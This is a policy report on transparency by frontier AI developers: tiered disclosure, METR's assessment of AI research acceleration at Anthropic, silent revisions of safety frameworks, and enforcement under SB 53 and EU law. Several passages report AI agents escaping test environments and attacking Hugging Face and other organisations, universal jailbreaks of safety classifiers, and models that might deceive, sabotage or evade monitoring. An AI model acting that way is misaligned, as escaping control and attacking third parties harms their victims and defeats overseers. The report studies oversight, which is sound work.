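A developer can show a detail to a few people who agree to keep it secret, rather than publish it or hide it from everyone. Supporters of tiered disclosure would give the public a developer's conclusions and a general account of its methods, and give outside assessors and governments the evidence. Experts could then check whether the developer had tested its safeguards properly, without attackers learning how the safeguards work.

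METR suggested several ways to do this in a preliminary note from June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, developers could share information with government bodies, with outside researchers or through trusted intermediaries. Belfield wants the sharing to start before training, which would let a government hear about a large run while the company could still change its plans.

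Anthropic makes a similar argument in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computation and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

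### Sorting information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues have worked out in detail what a developer should report about the models it uses internally. They include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, writing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. They sort the information into four categories:

| Category | What the developer would report | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
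|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the company's internal computation | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress inside the company | Competitors learn about its strategy and may speed up | Publish relative figures; tell regulators about model families first and the public after a short delay |
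| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can judge how much damage a faulty model could do | Competitors learn how the company works; weak oversight attracts criticism | Publish a general description; give assessors the details |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards the company uses, how it has tried to break them, and how models score on misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses and suggest repairs | Attackers or a misaligned model learn what to evade | Publish a general account; send details through secure channels |
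| Governance | Which uses the company bans, who has access, and how it handles incidents and reviews its rules | Outsiders can see whether the rules cover obvious dangers | Poor practices embarrass the company, which may examine itself less closely; others may use them as an excuse | Publish a summary; let assessors keep their reviews confidential |

Some safety information is much more useful to attackers than the rest. A description of alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, rarely reveals a specific weakness. A description of a monitoring system might reveal one, so Charnock and colleagues would send it to assessors and regulators through the kind of encrypted channels auditors already use.

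Anthropic and OpenAI have already given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways past the filters, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. If the companies had published the same material, attackers could have looked for the same weaknesses.

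If a company won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with these:

- Which worrying behaviours does it monitor, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- Which safeguards does it use internally?
- What share of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

One proposal would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if they start using internal models in a significantly different way. A system card normally comes out with a release, so it can miss months of internal use.

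For now, they would let each developer decide what goes in the public report and what goes in the private one. They admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can later use the written record against them. That deterrent works only if someone outside the company sees enough of the evidence to notice a discrepancy.

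### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough trial of tiered disclosure so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the company's research, since rapid acceleration could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews.

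METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, staff surveys and measures of how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

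METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data differently, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. After weighing the other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

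METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

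Readers did get some weaker evidence from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence, partly because someone can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

The redactions matter most for METR's finding that it saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. An outsider with less information could easily have reached one of the views that METR later abandoned, and the public has even less than METR had at the start.

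METR acknowledged that it had not achieved transparency about the evidence. Much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and the public can't examine that evidence, compare it with other sources and reach its own conclusion. METR said readers have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the danger that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, although it was still weighing the pros and cons.

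This defence is convincing for withholding the methods behind the speedup. It is weaker for withholding a total, such as how much algorithmic efficiency improved in a year, although publishing a total could still encourage a competitor to invest more in algorithms. Of McCandlish's two reasons, keeping a roadmap from reckless developers could protect everyone, while keeping commercial secrets mainly protects Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

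Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. That is a reasonable view of a voluntary assessment, because Anthropic could have refused to take part. It is a weaker defence of permanent tiered disclosure, because a law could give assessors access without giving the company the final say over what they publish.

### What assessors can find

An assessor can compare what a company tells the public with what it writes in private. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the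 private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is the best evidence so far for giving assessors private material, because readers of the public report could not have compared it with the private estimate. It also counts against Charnock and colleagues' view that developers have little reason to mislead. Even if Anthropic did not intend to mislead, it gave the public a less worrying picture than its private estimate supported.

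METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, almost four months later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

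METR had found different problems in its May review, where it judged Anthropic's February argument about automated research inadequately supported. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a staff survey, and METR discovered that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to show much about the risk.

More seriously, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of the work. Six months later, METR concluded that this was probably happening at Anthropic.

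METR still agreed in May that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. An assessor that had only Anthropic's report would probably have rejected both the argument and the conclusion. METR published its original review alongside a version updated for Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what the company had first written.

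Assessors still depend on a developer to show them the right material. During its assessment at Anthropic, METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. After an earlier review, METR said its review practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game them. The public can therefore rely on METR's findings more for exposing honest mistakes and unclear wording than for exposing deliberate deception.

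### Who chooses the assessor

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its assessments. Donors fund it, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so a company can't cut off its income. But companies give METR free access to their models, and they can withdraw that access.

METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, Bot Mutiny reported. It also disclosed that one member of the team at Anthropic had been in talks about a job there and had declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

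METR described the effects of such pressure most frankly in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, and had answered questionnaires about capabilities, internal use and monitoring. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small edits in response to their comments.

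Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part, for example if METR's private report alarmed its managers. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admitted that some interesting supporting details had been redacted without a note.

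METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced the rules of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it challenged redactions only when they passed a relatively high bar. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader of the summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

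Even mild pressure of this kind can make a clean review much less informative. Suppose that 20% of risk reports have a serious flaw and that an assessor never raises a false alarm. If the assessor finds and publishes 80% of the serious flaws, a report that passes its review has about a 5% chance of containing one. If it publishes only 30%, the chance rises to about 15%, not much better than the 20% for an unreviewed report. METR's criticisms in May and November are therefore useful beyond their content, because they show that METR will sometimes contradict a company that gives it access.

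Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose the most sympathetic of several qualified assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that experts are concerned because Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. Both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

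If a regulator appointed the evaluator, the company could no longer choose its own, though it might still influence the regulator. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that when evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and independent. Heavy redaction weakens that check most when the company chose the evaluator.

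### Keeping the evidence safe

Every organisation that receives a developer's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole an access key for public AI models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed.

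METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. It called both incidents near-misses and invested more in security. An assessor that works with several competing developers is an unusually attractive target because a thief could get information about all of them from one place.

These incidents do not show whether governments would do better. Governments can impose legal duties of secrecy, but those duties do not stop a foreign intelligence service. A developer that met RAND's highest security level and then sent the same secrets to an ordinary government office would waste most of its effort.

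One solution is to send governments less information. California's Office of Emergency Services gets only summaries of developers' assessments of their internal models. A thief would learn relatively little by stealing the summaries, but officials can't check much with them either.

Another option is to leave the evidence with the developer and have assessors examine it there. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Government inspectors could work the same way without keeping a second copy of the company's files, though they would still remember some secrets.

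The evidence may also reach people who can do little about it. METR can criticise Anthropic but can't order it to change anything. Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic, as the writer Kelsey Piper had suggested, so that legislators could read the full METR report. Under a more complete system of tiered disclosure, a government with power over the company would see that evidence without a subpoena.

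### Better rules for redaction

The October arrangement gives METR more freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing the redacted material. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. McCandlish said this arrangement was separate from the heavily redacted assessment, which had begun earlier.

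Anthropic is developing three levels of access for assessors. At the lowest level, an assessor investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, it sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge. METR has the highest level, with access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest level for its current review of the part of Anthropic's August report on chemical and biological weapons. Because some assessors need approval to publish, readers need to know an assessor's level of access before they take its silence as reassurance.

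Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The limit on architecture could matter for safety, because an assessor without that access may have to take a company's word that its models don't reason in a form people can't read, as METR did with the four companies in its earlier pilot. The EU's AI Office can request a detailed description of a model's architecture, so it could examine this question even if METR couldn't.

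A company could also explain its redactions better. METR's table for the Anthropic assessment lists the kinds of evidence that are missing, and METR can say whether a conclusion depends on that evidence. If Anthropic also gave a reason for each redaction, readers could distinguish commercial secrets from details that might help a reckless developer. METR found that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the redacted content, so an assessor would have to judge those on the public's behalf.

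METR has already had the access needed to do this. When METR wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

But an assessor who looks only at marked redactions will miss anything the company never put in its report. Anthropic's February argument about automated research relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and that METR had not reviewed whether the company was right to leave this evidence out. Future assessors could ask what evidence a company used, whether or not it appears in the draft, and tell readers what the company left out.

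Some redactions could also expire. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing certain facts about internal models after a short delay, and the RAND study found that some algorithmic insights are valuable for only weeks. Anthropic could agree to review its redactions every few months and let METR restore any details that competitors had since learned. The public would get the evidence too late to influence the decisions of October 2026, but could still judge how well METR had interpreted it.

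## Whether publication has changed what AI developers do

When a published safety rule becomes inconvenient, a developer can either rewrite it or follow it anyway, perhaps by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. Supporters of mandatory publication are counting on developers to follow the rules they publish. Researchers have mostly studied rewrites, because anyone can compare two versions of a document, but few outsiders learn why a company held back a model or ran another test.

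### Counting unannounced changes

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu measured how much of this rewriting developers disclose. The study covers all 12 developers that had published a framework. It uses 43 framework files, including some that a developer had replaced without changing the version number, and each developer's own account of its changes. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, making 19 revisions in total, and Zhu traced 12 of these revisions commitment by commitment.

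A commitment here is any statement that the developer will, intends to or may do something, including a description of its current practice. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, the threshold or trigger that activates it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and so is dropping an item from a list introduced by "including", but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not.

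Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change was announced (A). If the account named the commitment or its general type, but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced (P). Otherwise it was silent (S). The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

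lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

### Anthropic's move to version 3.0

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Zhu classed 28 of the changes as announced, 31 as partially announced and 27 as silent, which gives

strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 = 67%

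lenient rate = 27 / 86 = 31%

Anthropic published an account of this revision that ran to more than 14,000 words, and Zhu counts the most important change as announced. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would pause training if a model in pretraining became as capable as one that needed the company's ASL-3 security standard, and would not resume until it had met that standard. In the corresponding passage of version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The company explained that it wanted commitments that it could keep on its own and that were "difficult but still achievable".

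Other changes were harder to find. Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and its account of the changes did not mention this. It also moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. The old policy had called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computation. Anthropic announced a new schedule for risk reports but did not say that it had dropped this trigger.

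The rate weights each of these changes equally. Anthropic's account did disclose that the company had loosened its promise to stop training, a change that matters more than the missing list. A high rate therefore shows that readers can't reconstruct a revision from the developer's account, but not whether the developer hid the worst changes.

Anthropic was less open about an earlier change. Its 2023 framework committed it to pausing scaling, delaying deployment or both whenever it couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog.

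### Results across developers

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Zhu found no account of the other four, all of which were xAI's. Across the eight, 252 of 392 material changes, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), were silent under the strict reading, compared with 30% under the lenient reading. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

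Longer accounts were not much better. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, does work, though readers still have to decide which edits matter. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the move to version 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the company's prose accounts omitted two of them under the strict reading.

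Developers mostly loosened the commitments they already had. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated one. That share would fall to 48% if the 173 commitments that developers added were included and all counted as improvements. The study is therefore better evidence that developers retreat from particular promises than that their frameworks have become weaker overall, because counting changes doesn't show whether a new promise makes up for an old one.

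Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient reading, the figures are nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to describe weakenings more vaguely. Google DeepMind, for example, used to set one of its thresholds at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. It removed the number and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. An outsider could have compared the old threshold with an estimate like METR's for Anthropic, but the new one gives no figure to compare. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to conceal anything, because the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

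The study's biggest weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass and repeated it three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. These two agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. On that question, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

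Zhu also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes. During the rechecking, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is more reliable. Nobody has applied the same measure to another industry's safety standards, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusual.

### Frameworks after January 2026

SB 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since 1 January 2026. Zhu found a strict rate of 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. The share of weakenings fell from 78% to 72%. These differences are weak evidence of the law's effect, because only the later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver. A justification also doesn't have to list what changed. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and its direction, which a redline would satisfy.

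Some individual revisions show the influence of regulation more clearly. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and explained that the new schedule aligns with "regulatory obligations". The EU Code calls for a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have relaxed a voluntary commitment to match the legal minimum.

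xAI made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026. It had previously set a numerical limit for releasing a system, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. It replaced this with a general standard of acceptable risk. If xAI is a large frontier developer under SB 53 and the revision was material in the law's sense, the company owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement about it. SB 53 does not define a material modification, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments rather than the whole framework, so this is a question for the attorney general rather than a proven breach.

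### Scores for the documents

Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the twelve frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

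The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company that copied its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so a large part of the gap is not due to missing knowledge. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company that ignored an excellent framework would score higher than a careful company with a short one. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to improving companies' own risk management than to external accountability. Their study came out in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so scoring the current frameworks on the same criteria would at least show whether the law had improved the documents.

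The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of what a company might disclose, including its data, computation and the effects of its models after release. It scores each company out of 100. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition by Wan, Klyman and colleagues. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall came from new questions and newly included companies. Still, scores did not improve steadily over three rounds of publication, so reputation alone looks like a weak incentive to disclose.

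### Training summaries and the threat of fines

The EU's training summaries offer a better test of whether legal duties matter, because the duty to publish began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. In March 2026, an article in Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published a summary in line with the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that providers were delaying publication until August 2026, each waiting for another to publish first, and that they didn't want to admit how similar their pretraining data were.

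By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, AIAL had found 39 summaries and reported that many more providers had complied. It has since found 80, including some from all three companies. The three companies were already under the same duty in March, and the most obvious change since then is the threat of fines, although new models and press attention may explain part of the increase. This is good evidence that an enforceable duty leads companies to publish, and that they may not do so without the threat of penalties.

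The quality of the summaries is less encouraging. AIAL grades each one from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness. It has graded 64 and is still evaluating the other 16. Only 11 received a B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 received a D+ or worse. The grades for some of the providers are:

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
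| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The article in Tech Policy Press argued that well-funded companies could manage this work. Those companies could afford it, but several of the best-scoring developers set out to train on open data, so they have less to lose by describing their data.

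AIAL's preliminary analysis also lists 46 models that need a summary but don't have one, including models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If that list is right, providers have published about 63% of the summaries they should have. The figure in August was 66%, although AIAL's count of missing summaries then left out models with a 2027 deadline.

A provider can file a summary without changing how it collects data. The grades don't show whether having to describe its data led any company to buy more licences, stop crawling certain sites or remove personal information.

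### A threshold that triggered safeguards

Ideally, researchers would test whether publication changes conduct by comparing developers that publish with similar ones that don't. This is difficult at the frontier because there are few companies and the largest publish something. The laws also took effect in the same year as a series of hacks by AI agents, several government investigations and a rapid improvement in models, any of which could have made companies more careful. The best remaining evidence therefore comes from individual decisions by developers.

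In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it activated the associated safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), these included automated monitoring and a programme that limited advanced capabilities to trusted users.

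Supporters of published frameworks hope for this sequence, and OpenAI applied the rule in a doubtful case. But it is hard to know what the company would have done without the framework, because a model that helps hackers can bring lawsuits and angry customers, which gave OpenAI other reasons to add protections. OpenAI also wrote the threshold before SB 53 took effect, so the example is better evidence about voluntary frameworks than about the law.

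The same release led to the first public accusation of violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project said OpenAI had left out another set of safeguards that its framework required for such a model. The safeguards were meant to protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

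OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its interpretation in the report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

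A company that can interpret its own rule in this way can change how it applies the rule without revising the text, so Zhu's method would not detect the change.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models in large-scale internal use. In September the Midas Project made its second complaint, about the missing risk tiers. In a statement that Forlini reported, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

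That reply suggests that OpenAI treats the document it wrote for SB 53 as a description for regulators, and its older framework as its working rules. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber rating, "Critical", under the older framework, so the missing tiers don't show that OpenAI skipped testing altogether.

### Conduct after the Hugging Face attack

The attack is the most serious evidence that developers may not keep their published assurances during training. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control, yet failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told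 it about the attack.

OpenAI changed more after the attack became public. It told the Associated Press that it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying misaligned agents. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it published rules for disclosing such incidents on 16 September. In them it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Reuters noted that AI companies had often disclosed escapes weeks or months late.

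OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

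These responses are stronger evidence for the effect of exposing a failure than for the effect of publishing a framework. Even then, publicity was only one of the pressures on OpenAI. The failure had a victim, and OpenAI faced investigations and had discovered that its test environment didn't work.

### The enforcement record

Neither of the Midas Project's complaints is known to have led to a penalty. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin. California did not cite SB 53 on the front page of its November complaint against OpenAI.

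California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, a company can publish a good deal about its safety practices and still withhold the facts an investigator most needs, even under subpoena.

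California's training-data law, AB 2013, has even less of a track record. In a commentary on xAI's challenge to the law, LawAI noted that the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement.

The EU's AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied with the duty to publish training summaries, according to AIAL. The Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

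The European case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. The companies could argue that it covers models still being tested, while Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A decision would help establish whether the EU's rules apply to a model before its release. OpenAI has asked California to extend the state's own law to that stage.

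## What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

Older industries offer better tests of disclosure than frontier AI does, because disclosure laws have often covered some companies and spared others like them. Economists compare how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If A is the average outcome for companies under the law and C is the average for the comparison group,

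estimated effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the law, but they can't observe what would have happened afterwards without it.

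### Mines and carbon emissions

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety clause to the Dodd-Frank Act, which mostly reformed the financial industry. Mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must now list serious safety violations, proposed penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, most of these companies must tell investors within four business days.

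All of this was already public. The federal mine safety agency had posted inspection results online since 2000, typically within 24 hours. But few people visited the site, and it listed results by mine, so outsiders had to work out a company's overall record themselves.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 companies under the new rule with other American mines. Violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. As safety improved, coal mines produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

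The disaster itself might have made mines safer. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. This would distort the comparison only if the disaster affected companies under the rule more than the others. To check, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 safety law that followed similar disasters but covered every mine. They found that the two groups responded alike. The groups had also followed similar trends for the ten years before Dodd-Frank.

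Investors seem to be part of the explanation. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after it reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that mutual-fund ownership fell more than twice as much when the company reported the danger to investors as when the danger appeared only on the agency's website.

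Since 2013, the United Kingdom has required companies incorporated there and listed on a major stock exchange to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Verified emissions figures for many individual sites were already public through the European Union's carbon market, so the rule mainly saved readers the work of adding them up.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared emissions from individual sites before and after Britain's disclosure rule. British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to listed companies elsewhere in Europe, with no significant change in their gross margins. Companies with more sites, more industries and more of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

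The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In an earlier version of their paper, Downar and colleagues estimated a reduction of 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16%, using figures that companies had reported voluntarily and estimates by private firms. The 2013 rule also introduced other environmental reporting, which may have contributed to the reduction. Because the carbon market covers only Europe, Downar and colleagues could not rule out that companies had moved some emissions elsewhere.

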